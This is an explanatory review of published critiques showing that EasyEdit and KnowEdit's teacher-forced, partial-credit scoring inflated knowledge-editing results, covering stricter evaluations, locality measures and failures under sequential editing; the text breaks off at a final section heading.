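# Outside critiques of how EasyEdit and KnowEdit evaluate knowledge editing

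## What do EasyEdit and KnowEdit measure, and how is an edit scored?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, means changing a trained language model's answers about one chosen fact without retraining the model. For example, a model whose training data ended in 2020 answers "Donald Trump" when asked who is president of the United States. By 2021 that answer was out of date. The model's owner could retrain it at great cost, put a reminder before every question, or edit it. An editing program takes the question and the new answer, "Joe Biden", and returns a model that should give the new answer and otherwise behave as before. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates its software with this edit.

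EasyEdit is a toolkit from ZJUNLP, Huajun Chen's group at Zhejiang University, that collects many editing methods behind one interface. According to the group's home page, Chen is a full professor of computer science, directs a joint research centre with Alibaba and Ant Group, and is the leading founder of OpenKG, an open community for Chinese knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between entries). He shares authorship of the editing papers with Ningyu Zhang, an associate professor, and many students. One of the students, Yunzhi Yao, was first author of the group's survey of the field, *Editing Large Language Models*, in May 2023. EasyEdit followed that summer. In January 2024, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced KnowEdit, a benchmark (a fixed collection of test cases), together with a long review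 of editing methods.

Many methods scored extremely well on the factual tests in these papers, but outside researchers later found the scores inflated. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing what the methods do and how the toolkit marks an answer.

### The methods

Language models of this kind have attention layers and feed-forward layers, and some evidence suggests that the feed-forward layers work roughly like a lookup table for facts. ROME (Meng et al., 2022) builds on that idea. It finds the layer that matters most for recalling a fact and makes a small (rank-one) change to its weights. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and can write many facts in one batch. AlphaEdit adds a step to this approach that projects the planned change into the "null space" of the knowledge to be preserved, keeping only the part that should not affect how the layer responds to those other facts.

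MEND instead uses a second network, the editor, which is trained in advance to take the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would produce and convert it into a more controlled one.

FT-M is close to ordinary fine-tuning. It trains a single feed-forward layer on the new fact and masks out the question so that only the answer counts in the training loss. An older variant, FT-L, trains the model to predict all the answer's tokens from one position, which is not how language models normally learn. EasyEdit's developers added FT-M in March 2024 in response to a user's GitHub issue, and they thank that user in the project's README.

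GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and add memory. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits. When a question is close enough to an entry, the stored value replaces the model's internal state at that point. WISE stores edited facts in a side memory next to the main memory, and a router sends each question to one or the other. WISE is the Zhejiang group's own method, from June 2024, so the toolkit is used to score its developers' own method as well as other groups' methods.

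The editing method IKE puts worked examples of the new fact in the prompt before the question, and changes none of the model's weights.

### What counts as a good edit

Wang and colleagues test an edit for four main properties, including reliability and generalization. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generalization is how often it does so when the tester rewords the question, for instance to "The leader of the United States is".

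Locality measures how far a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit. It compares each answer with the model's own answer before the edit, so an unchanged wrong answer gets full marks. This is sensible because locality is meant to test whether the edit disturbed anything else, but a high score doesn't show that the model was right in the first place.

Portability measures how often the model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning. If an edit makes Joe Biden president, the model's answer to "Who is the First Lady?" should change too. Zhang and colleagues also count two simpler cases as portability. One refers to the subject by another name, and the other reverses the relation. For example, if an edit gives Ann a new husband, the model should also name Ann as his wife.

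The toolkit also records time, memory use and "fluency", a measure of how varied the word pairs and triples in the model's output are. Fluency drops when an edited model starts repeating itself, but it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

KnowEdit merges reliability and generalization into one figure, edit success. It also makes locality harder, by asking about close neighbours of the edited fact, such as other attributes of the same person. The group assembled it by cleaning and reorganizing six existing datasets:

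| Dataset | Type of edit | What the edit changes | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData recent | insertion | facts that entered Wikidata after July 2022 | 1,266 |
| ZsRE | modification | answers to short factual questions | 1,230 |
| WikiBio | modification | false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3 | 1,392 |
| WikiData counterfact | modification | facts about popular subjects, with a false answer as the target | 885 |
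| ConvSent | modification | a chatbot's sentiment about one topic | 800 |
| Sanitation | erasure | private details, with "I don't know" as the target | 80 |

(The current README gives 1,301 test cases for ZsRE.)

The last two datasets, ConvSent and Sanitation, are scored differently. On ConvSent the reply must carry the right sentiment and stay on topic, and on Sanitation the model must say that it doesn't know. The near-perfect results all came from the factual datasets. The best edit success on ConvSent was 62.75, and three of the eight methods scored zero on Sanitation.

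### How the toolkit marks an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. In ordinary use it predicts one token, adds it to the text, predicts the next from the lengthened text, and carries on until it produces a stop signal. This is autoregressive decoding. EasyEdit's original scoring does something else:

1. It joins the question and the correct answer into one text and feeds the whole text to the edited model.
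2. At each position in the answer, it takes the token that the model rates likeliest, given the question and the correct answer up to that point.
3. It compares these tokens with the correct ones, position by position. The share that agree is the score for that edit.
4. It averages the scores over all the edits.

ZJUNLP's *Evaluate*, the documentation page for the scoring code, describes the middle steps. The first step appears in the code, which *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. Yang and most of the co-authors work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

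For a question *x* and a correct answer of *n* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{v}\; p(v \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}) = y_i\Big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the model's likeliest token *v* is the right one and as 0 if it isn't. Everything hangs on the terms *y*₁ to *y*ᵢ₋₁. They are the correct tokens, supplied by the tester. In ordinary use the model's own earlier tokens would stand there, mistakes included. Supplying the correct ones is called teacher forcing, and the share of tokens that agree is the match ratio.

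Yang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad", which they treat as five tokens for simplicity. The model first predicts "Beyoncé", which counts as an error. The evaluation then supplies the correct token, "BC", and the model correctly predicts "Jean". It misses "and", but the evaluation supplies that too, and the model correctly predicts "Toby" and "Gad". Three of the five tokens match, so the edit scores 60 percent. When the model in the illustration generates an answer without being given the correct tokens, it writes "Beyoncé is the writer".

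In the example, scoring also stops at the end of the correct answer, so anything the model would have written after "Gad" doesn't affect the result. Yang and colleagues use the term "synthetic evaluation" for the combination of a question with no instruction around it, teacher forcing, output cut to the length of the correct answer, and the match ratio.

Locality is scored in much the same way, except that the output is compared with the tokens from before the edit instead of the correct answer. In the README's example, the output tokens are [29, 234, 334] before the edit and [29, 234, 333] after it, so two of three are unchanged and the score is 66.67. Whether that score is fair depends on what the third token was. If the three tokens spell out a year and the last one holds the final digit, the model now gives a different year, and a person checking the answer would say it had changed.

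It is unclear which scoring rule produced KnowEdit's published figures. Zhang and colleagues write that the model generates its answers by greedy autoregressive decoding, and their formula for edit success gives credit only when the whole answer matches. That is much stricter than the procedure in the documentation. But they ran all the experiments with EasyEdit, and its README describes token-level teacher forcing as the toolkit's original evaluation method. One published score suggests that they used the token-level method. On ZsRE, which has 1,230 test cases, FT-M has an edit success of 99.98. If only complete matches earned credit, a single failure would lower a perfect score to 99.92, or to 99.96 if the reworded questions count as separate tests. A score of 99.98 is therefore hard to reach without partial credit.

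### The published scores

Wang and colleagues tested eight methods on ZsRE with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. Six of them scored as follows, in percent:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.00 | 99.98 | 69.19 | 67.56 |
| GRACE | 99.22 | 0.43 | 100.00 | 56.87 |
| MEND | 94.24 | 90.27 | 97.04 | 56.95 |
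| MEMIT | 92.94 | 85.97 | 99.49 | 60.64 |
| ROME | 92.45 | 87.04 | 99.63 | 57.47 |
| FT-L | 56.94 | 52.02 | 96.32 | 51.03 |

GRACE's generalization score of 0.43 probably means 43 percent, written as a fraction in a table of percentages. Yang and colleagues later measured 0.319, or about 32 percent, for GRACE on ZsRE with the same style of scoring and the chat version of the same model.

GRACE changes the model's output only when a question is close to one it has stored. Most portability questions are presumably too far from any stored question to trigger it, so its portability score of 56.87 should be about what the unedited model gets from partial credit alone. ROME's 57.47 and MEND's 56.95 are barely higher. If this reading is right, a portability score in the high fifties is weak evidence that the model can reason with the new fact.

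KnowEdit's edit success scores, on the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, are similar to those in the toolkit paper. On ZsRE, the revised figures from November 2024 are 99.98 for FT-M, 96.77 for ROME, 96.74 for MEND and 95.37 for MEMIT. But ROME's locality score fell from 99.63 in the toolkit paper to 53.67 on KnowEdit's version of ZsRE, for which the group had collected new locality questions. The switch to the chat model may account for some of the drop, but most of it probably comes from the choice of questions.

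FT-M gets a near-perfect score, while FT-L, which trains the same layer, scores only 53.93 on the same test. FT-M changes the training loss so that the model learns to predict each token of the answer from the question and the correct tokens before it. For the edited question, the test checks those same predictions, so FT-M's score shows little more than that the training worked on its own training example.

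### Where the scoring came from, and how it spread

The Zhejiang group's EasyEdit inherited this procedure from earlier work. Yang and colleagues found it in the code released with ROME in 2022, where the evaluation script adds the correct answer to the prompt, and in the 2023 code for IKE. PMET and EMMET, two later relatives of ROME and MEMIT, also adopted it, as did WISE and a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues of whether editing can really correct a model's false statements. Yang and colleagues describe the inheritance as inadvertent, and they criticize the procedure as a habit of the whole field, not of EasyEdit alone.

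Teacher forcing was easy to adopt for scoring edits because it is already a standard part of training language models, where it keeps learning stable. It also takes little compute, since a single pass through the model can score every token of the answer.

A shared toolkit can easily spread a scoring method because it saves researchers from writing their own. Before EasyEdit, each method came with its own code and test set-up, and Wang and colleagues built the toolkit so that people could compare methods directly. A researcher with a new method writes one function, which takes a model and a list of edits and returns the edited model. The command that makes the edit also returns scores for reliability, generalization, locality and portability. A researcher with a new dataset renames its fields to fit those four measures. Neither has to decide how to score an answer, so a lab could easily publish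 teacher-forced scores without having considered that choice.

By July 2024, EasyEdit had 1,610 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 196 forks (copies other people had made to work on) on GitHub, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Stars measure interest more than use, but the critics also used EasyEdit. Yang and colleagues ran all six methods they tested through it.

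## How much of the reported success came from the scoring?

Yang and colleagues scored the same edits twice, once with the older synthetic evaluation and once with a replacement they call WILD ("Without Intervention, Live Decoding"). On Llama-2-7b-chat, the six methods averaged 96.8 percent under the older evaluation and 38.5 percent under WILD.

"The Mirage of Model Editing" introduced QAEdit, a dataset of 19,249 questions taken from three ordinary question-answering tests: 3,610 from Natural Questions (real Google searches), 11,313 from TriviaQA (trivia websites) and 4,326 from SimpleQA (short factual questions written for OpenAI). A typical entry is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". GPT-4 reworded each question for the generalization test.

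Yang and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered incorrectly, which left between 10,213 and 12,715 questions. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, a set-up known as single editing.

WILD differs from the old scoring in four ways. A short instruction ("Please answer the question:") comes before the question. The model writes its own answer without seeing the correct one. It stops after producing a full stop, a line break or an end-of-text marker. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then marks the whole answer right or wrong. In the example of the song "If I Were a Boy", the old scoring gave three marks out of five, but WILD gives the answer "Beyoncé is the writer" zero.

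These are the reliability scores on QAEdit for Llama-2-7b-chat, in percent:

| Method | Old scoring | WILD |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

The old scoring put all six methods within about 7 points of each other. Under WILD, the gap between the best and worst is 60 points, and WISE drops from second place to fifth. A score of 38.5 percent is still a gain, because the unedited model had failed all of these questions.

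Harder questions can't explain much of the fall. Averaged over all three models, the old scoring gives 95.6 percent on both QAEdit and ZsRE, while WILD gives 38.9 percent on QAEdit and 43.8 percent on ZsRE. Switching from ZsRE to QAEdit therefore lowers the average by at most about 5 points, while switching from the old scoring to WILD lowers it by more than 50 on either dataset.

### Which part of the scoring mattered most?

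Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one part at a time. They used 3,000 random QAEdit questions and Llama-3-8b, and left out MEND, which doesn't work with that model. The table below gives scores as percentages, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
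| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Model writes freely | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judge marks the answer as a whole | 75.1 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| Natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

FT-M loses 6 points from the instruction, 14 from free writing, 5 from whole-answer marking and 22 from natural stopping. WISE loses 7, 25, 11 and 37 points from the same steps. Natural stopping causes the largest loss for every method except GRACE.

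In this experiment, leaking the length of the correct answer raised the score more than leaking its content. The paper's abstract calls teacher forcing the worst fault because it leaks both. That is fair if both leaks count as teacher forcing, but a tester can remove one and keep the other.

If a model always picks its most likely token, the content leak can change only how much partial credit wrong answers get. Suppose the model predicts every token of an answer correctly under teacher forcing, when the tester supplies the correct tokens before it. When the model writes freely, its first token is still right, so it predicts the second from the same text, and so on to the end. Teacher forcing and free generation therefore agree on which answers are completely right.

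The published figures allow a rough estimate of that partial credit. With the instruction in place, 71.8 percent of FT-M's answers match the target exactly. The other 28.2 percent must have earned, on average, about 78 percent of the available credit under teacher forcing and about 29 percent when the model wrote freely. For WISE, the same calculation gives about 70 and 24 percent. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores mainly in combination with the match ratio, since supplying the correct tokens would barely raise a method's score if partly correct answers earned no credit.

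Much of the inflation remains when an evaluation drops teacher forcing but keeps the rest of the scoring method. *HoReN* (2026), which presents a newer editing method, makes only this change. The models generate their own output, but it has exactly as many tokens as the target, and the score is still the match ratio.

GRACE fails earlier than the others, presumably because the few words of instruction push most questions too far from the stored ones. It scores 41.2 percent in the second row, but the judge later accepts only 0.3 percent of its answers, so nearly all of the 41.2 percent must be partial credit for wrong answers.

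### Is extra text after a right answer an editing failure?

Letting the model stop on its own lowers scores the most, so the critique depends heavily on whether that drop is fair. Yang and colleagues give examples of what the old scoring cut off. When asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. When asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, another began with the target answer, "April 1st", and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

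One could object that this has little to do with editing. Base models are trained to continue text, not to answer questions and stop, and they often keep generating text after they have answered. Mistral-7b is a base model, and Llama-3-8b, which Meta also offers in an "Instruct" version, appears to be one too.

Most of the evidence is against this explanation. WILD stops at the first full stop or line break, so it doesn't penalize a model that finishes its sentence and then rambles. Before any editing, the base model Llama-3-8b got 8,782 of the 19,249 questions right (46 percent), compared with 34 percent for the Llama-2 chat model. If Yang and colleagues marked those answers by the same rules, which seems likely, the base models can't always have rambled. FT-M also does only slightly better on the chat model (61.1 percent) than on Llama-3-8b (56.0 percent on the full set of questions).

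The edit itself is a likelier cause. The target in QAEdit is a bare name or date, so an edit makes that string very probable without training the model on what should follow it. The format of the question also matters. Natural stopping lowers FT-M's score from 100 percent to 20.2 percent without the instruction, and from 75.1 to 52.8 percent with it. Better prompts or a stop signal in the training target might recover some of the loss, and Yang and colleagues list reliable stopping as a goal for future methods.

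The judge is also strict. In one example in Yang and colleagues' prompt, an answer that repeats the correct names of Barack Obama's daughters several times counts as incorrect. By that rule the Röntgen answer gets zero, although a reader would learn the right name from it. The paper doesn't break the failures down into repetitions, irrelevant additions and false statements. A more forgiving judge would probably put FT-M between 52.8 and 75.1 percent in this test, and WISE between 10.8 and 48.2. Even the upper figures are far below the 100 and 90.8 percent from the old scoring.

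Sometimes the later text undoes the edit. In *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, He, Song and colleagues (2025) edited a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. One edit was meant to change the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth, to "Dagobert". The model began with "Dagobert?", continued "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I. A test that stopped after "Dagobert" would have counted this as a success.

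### What did unedited models score?

A score of 97 percent after an edit means little without the score before it. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports scores before editing on three of the KnowEdit datasets, following KnowEdit's own evaluation setting. Llama-2-7B chat already scored 37.5 percent on ZsRE, 47.4 percent on WikiData recent and 61.4 percent on WikiBio.

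Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the model already knew many of the answers, since nobody had checked that it got the questions wrong before editing. For ZsRE, at least, the main reason is probably partial credit. When He and colleagues tested the same chat model on KnowEdit's version of ZsRE, they let it write freely and had another model judge the answers. The unedited model scored 2.5 percent. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found a similar gap with an older model, GPT-J, which scored 27.8 percent on ZsRE under teacher forcing and 6.6 percent when it generated its answers. Under the old scoring, a method that changed nothing could therefore get more than a third of the marks.

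Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from questions that each model had been shown to answer wrongly, sampling about 2,000 per model, so every method starts from zero accuracy. FT-M had scored 100 percent or just under on the three older datasets, but it corrected only about 60 percent of these errors on Llama-2-7B and on Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues found a similar result for FT-M with different questions.

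GRACE ranks first at correcting errors in HalluEditBench but last under WILD. This is probably because HalluEditBench repeats the edited question exactly, while WILD adds an instruction. Even in HalluEditBench, GRACE scores below the unedited model on reworded and reversed questions.

Scores can also be unfair when a model writes freely, because some datasets count an answer as correct if the expected words appear anywhere in the output. Pohl and colleagues describe a model completing a sentence about where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. The expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote that he worked in the Italian Parliament, and three sentences later that he was born in Rome, so the answer was counted as correct. When they checked 200 examples by hand, they found that longer outputs produced more of these false positives, especially for an editor that retrieves facts and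 adds them to the prompt. WILD avoids this particular error by having a judge read the answer, but its scores then depend on the judge.

The scoring can also change which method ranks first. In the same study, MEMIT came first on the CounterFact dataset when success only required the model to rate the new answer as more likely than the old one. When GPT-J had to write the answer, MEMIT fell behind both methods that put the new fact in the prompt.

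### Does putting the fact in the prompt work better?

Yang and colleagues didn't test methods of that kind, which they acknowledge may do better on question answering. They describe their work as proof that the evaluation problems exist, not as a survey of every method and model. The three models they tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

He and colleagues fill part of the gap by running twelve existing methods in EasyEdit, letting the models write freely and having a judge score the answers. They also tested a simple method of their own, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which stores each new fact as a sentence and leaves the model unchanged. For each question, a search program finds the stored sentences closest in meaning. The language model picks the relevant one, if any, and answers with that sentence in the prompt.

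The table shows some of their single-edit results on ZsRE, in percent. The model is an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 |
| WISE | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| ICE (fact in the prompt) | 66.0 | 66.0 | 56.5 |
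| IKE (fact and examples in the prompt) | 94.0 | 97.0 | 38.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 |

The gap is large, and it is just as clear on portability. But the comparison favors the prompt-based methods. ICE and IKE are given the right fact with each question, which in practice someone would have to find first. SCR searches for the fact itself, but only one is stored, so there is little to search. The test also covers only 100 facts, and He and colleagues have an interest in SCR doing well. These limitations don't seem enough to explain a 40-point difference.

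Even a correct free answer may not show that a model has learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give "English" as the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models also completed the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". WILD would count that edit as a success because it asks only the ordinary question.

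### Was the damage to other knowledge measured properly?

In Yang and colleagues' single-edit results, the methods do much better on locality than on whether an edit takes hold. Under WILD, locality on QAEdit stays at about 85 percent or higher for every combination of method and model except FT-M on Llama-3-8b, where it falls from 91.7 percent under the old scoring to 61.0 percent.

In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual locality scores measure damage at all. Many papers test locality by checking whether the edited model still gives the dataset's answer to an unrelated question. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 such questions from ZsRE to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its answers agreed with the dataset only 33 percent of the time, so on most of the questions the model had no knowledge for an edit to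 destroy.

Teacher forcing hides the model's disagreement with the dataset. The model scored 37.6 percent by token matching on the questions where it disagreed, close to the 40.6 percent it scored where it agreed. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how predictably some words follow others. Once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was.

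Liu and colleagues then tested whether the usual locality score reflects damage. MEMIT's λ setting controls how strongly it protects other knowledge while writing new facts. They made 2,000 edits in one batch and repeated this with values of λ from 150 to 1.5 million. The token-matching score on ZsRE stayed between 39.4 and 43.4 percent. The unedited model scored 38.5 percent, so by this measure every edited model had better locality than the original.

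Their alternative drops the dataset's answers and compares the model with itself. For an unrelated question *q*, it takes the *k* tokens that the model rates likeliest to come next before the edit, *S*ₖ(*q*, θ), and the same list afterwards, *S*ₖ(*q*, θ\*), and calculates the overlap:

$$\text{overlap}_k(q) = \frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, this measures only whether the most likely next token stays the same after editing. It did for 82.6 percent of the questions at the strongest protection and 29.4 percent at the weakest. The measure also reverses the ranking of AlphaEdit and MEMIT. AlphaEdit has the higher score on the old ZsRE measure, 45.3 to 43.3, but its most likely token stays the same in only 32.6 percent of cases, compared with 46.0 percent for MEMIT.

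This criticism only partly applies to EasyEdit, because its locality score already compares the model's output with its own output before the edit. But it makes the comparison under teacher forcing, so easily predicted words can still inflate the score. The benchmark by He and colleagues avoids teacher forcing, but its locality score probably compares the model's answers with the dataset's. They define locality as agreement with the model's answers before the edit, which should give an unedited model 100 percent, yet their unedited reasoning model scores 15.5 on ZsRE.

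The overlap measure covers only the first token after the question, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so it misses an answer that starts the same way and then goes wrong. It can also count a harmless change as damage, such as when the model starts its answer with "The" instead of the name.

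## What happens after a thousand edits?

Most of the results so far come from single editing, which applies each edit to a fresh copy of the model. In practice, facts keep changing, so a model's owner would have to apply each correction to a model that already contains the earlier ones. Researchers call this sequential or lifelong editing.

If a model starts with weights *W*₀ and edit *i* changes them by Δ*W*ᵢ, single editing only ever tests one change at a time. After *n* edits, the owner is running

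$$W_n = W_0 + \Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2 + \dots + \Delta W_n$$

Side effects too small to notice after one edit can become serious as they accumulate over a thousand, and a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. Some methods also rely on information from the original model that becomes more outdated with each edit. MEND's editor network is trained on that model, and MEMIT uses statistics collected from it. A test that starts each edit from a fresh copy of the original model can't detect any of these problems.

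Researchers knew that editing could damage models before anyone criticized the scoring. In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli ran long sequences of ROME and MEMIT edits. The models gradually lost earlier edits and other abilities, then abruptly lost most of what remained. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang and colleagues found that even one ROME edit could ruin a model. That result came largely from an inconsistency in ROME's code, and the group's later tests use a corrected version. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), Li and colleagues found that existing methods preserved general abilities for only a few dozen edits.

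### A thousand edits under WILD

In "The Mirage of Model Editing", Yang and colleagues combined sequential editing with WILD, their stricter scoring method. They made 1,000 QAEdit edits one at a time and tested each model at the end, using questions that all three unedited models had got wrong. Each cell below gives reliability in percent, first for single edits and then after all 1,000.

| Method | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b | Llama-3-8b |
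|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1 → 53.1 | 56.2 → 45.4 | 56.0 → 22.9 |
| ROME | 58.5 → 0.1 | 55.5 → 0.1 | 69.1 → 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 → 0.2 | 56.3 → 0.2 | 64.9 → 0.0 |
| MEND | 33.3 → 0.0 | 54.4 → 0.0 | not tested |
| WISE | 21.6 → 19.5 | 2.4 → 6.0 | 12.1 → 7.2 |
| GRACE | 1.2 → 1.5 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 2.2 |

The two figures in a cell come from different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. FT-M averages 40.5 percent after the sequence of edits. The paper's text gives 9.3 percent as the average for the other methods, but the figures in its table average 9.3 percent only if FT-M is included, and about 3 percent without it.

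Sequential editing itself causes ROME, MEMIT and MEND to fail, though each had worked on a third or more of the single edits. The long sequence lowers the scores of the two memory-based methods, WISE and GRACE, much less, but their scores under WILD were already low.

Locality averages 21.3 percent, mostly because GRACE scores 100 percent on every model. The other methods average about 4 percent. GRACE leaves old answers alone but gets only about 2 percent of the new ones right. FT-M keeps many of its edits, but its locality is 7.2, 20.4 and 0.4 percent on the three models, so it has changed most of the models' other answers. WISE's locality is at least 97 percent after 1,000 ZsRE edits but at most 18.4 percent after 1,000 QAEdit edits.

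The older scoring also detects some of these failures. Under it, ROME, MEMIT and MEND score at most 11.4 percent after the same 1,000 edits, so their collapse doesn't depend on WILD. But FT-M still scores between 92.5 and 97.3 percent, and WISE between 52.6 and 80.2 percent.

An owner could also save up edits and make them in batches. Yang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3-8b, and no combination of method and batch size reached 30 percent after 1,000 edits. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 in one batch and got much worse as the batches shrank, while FT-M did best with one edit at a time.

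To see how the failures develop, they split 100 QAEdit questions into five batches of 20 and used MEMIT to edit in one batch at a time, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. Reliability on the first batch was high at first but fell sharply as later batches were added. The later batches also started with lower reliability.

### Half a million real updates

QAEdit's questions are ordinary trivia, but Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, used facts that had actually changed. To make their dataset, WikiBigEdit, they compared Wikidata snapshots from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs. They built their experiments on EasyEdit's code, and EasyEdit's developers later added WikiBigEdit to the toolkit.

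On Llama-2-7b, accuracy on the updated facts fell close to zero within about 250 edits for ROME, R-ROME (a corrected version of ROME) and MEMIT. WISE did about as well as looking the facts up for the first few hundred edits, but by 10,000 edits it was no better than the unedited model.

MEMIT's developers had reported 10,000 successful edits, so Thede and colleagues looked into the discrepancy. When they made all 10,000 edits in one batch, the model didn't collapse, though it answered the updated questions less accurately than before editing. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch went well, but the model collapsed during later ones. MEMIT's original result was for one large batch, which doesn't help someone who has to keep updating a model as facts change.

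They also tried two ordinary alternatives. In the first, a retrieval system stores every question with its answer, finds the two stored questions closest to a new one, and puts them in the prompt. The second is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In a variant called LoRA-Merge, they blended the trained model back into the previous one after each of eight periods, giving the previous weights three quarters of the total. These are the average scores for Llama-2-7b over all eight periods, in percent:

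| Approach | Updated facts | Reworded questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 49.9 | 47.7 | 43.9 |
| LoRA | 63.1 | 56.5 | 43.7 |
| LoRA-Merge | 67.4 | 62.0 | 50.3 |
| Retrieval | 96.2 | 84.9 | 51.1 |

Retrieval's score of 96.2 is unsurprising, since the test question is identical to a stored one. Its lead on reworded questions is more informative. Retrieval roughly doubles the time needed for an answer, and it helps little with questions that combine two facts, because the search found both facts only 10 percent of the time.

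Thede and colleagues don't state in their main text how they scored the answers, but their figures suggest that they gave partial credit. They report that the models failed 82 percent of the questions before any update, yet the unedited models score between 41 and 50 percent. If they did give partial credit, the modest gains from LoRA are hard to interpret. The collapse of ROME and MEMIT is more certain, because partial credit would have inflated their scores.

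### Damage that the edit scores miss

An edited model can also pass tests of its edits but fail at nearly everything else. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 CounterFact edits and then gave the models MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing scores about 0.25.

Anand ran MEMIT and AlphaEdit through EasyEdit with the toolkit's settings, and LoRA separately. Three of five pairings of model and method fell to the level of guessing:

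- AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.275.
- MEMIT on Mistral-7B scored 0.2425.
- LoRA with aggressive settings on Mistral-7B scored 0.2125.

MEMIT on Qwen scored 0.605, close to the unedited model's 0.6275. Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked normal. Edit success probably only required the model to assign a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, which a model can do even if it can't write a sensible sentence.

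Anand, the study's only author, used 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000 to compute the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other knowledge. This may have weakened the protection. The LoRA collapse is not evidence about EasyEdit. The count of five also seems to omit a gentler LoRA setting, which left Qwen's MMLU score at exactly 0.6275. All the MMLU scores in the paper are multiples of 0.0025, which suggests a test of only 400 questions. That is enough to tell 0.63 from 0.28, but not to rule out small losses.

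EasyEdit's data already included a commonsense reasoning test that users could run to look for this kind of damage. But such a test reveals accumulated damage only if someone runs it after the whole sequence of edits, and a researcher can report all four of the usual edit scores without doing so.

Anand's main subject was a subtler loss. Many deployed models answer with the help of retrieved documents, and they have to decide whether to believe a document that contradicts what they remember. For a question *q* about a fact that nobody had edited, and a passage *c*, Anand compared the model's remembered answer with a rival answer:

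$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{rival}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{remembered}} \mid q,c)$$

A high value means that the model favors the rival answer, and a very low value means that it favors the answer it has memorized. In Qwen, when the passage made a plain false claim, the spread of these values across facts shrank by 36 percent after the gentler LoRA edits and by 38 percent after MEMIT's. The edited models had become worse at distinguishing between cases. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no such effect.

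Anand then gave the models a correct, an outdated and a deliberately misleading retrieved document for every question. Accuracy fell from 59.2 percent to 45.4 after MEMIT and 47.1 after gentle LoRA. This is a stress test, since ordinary searches rarely return such a mix. Gentle LoRA also raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 9.8 to 29.0. Still, neither the usual edit scores nor MMLU would have revealed the drop in accuracy.

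### Do newer methods hold up?

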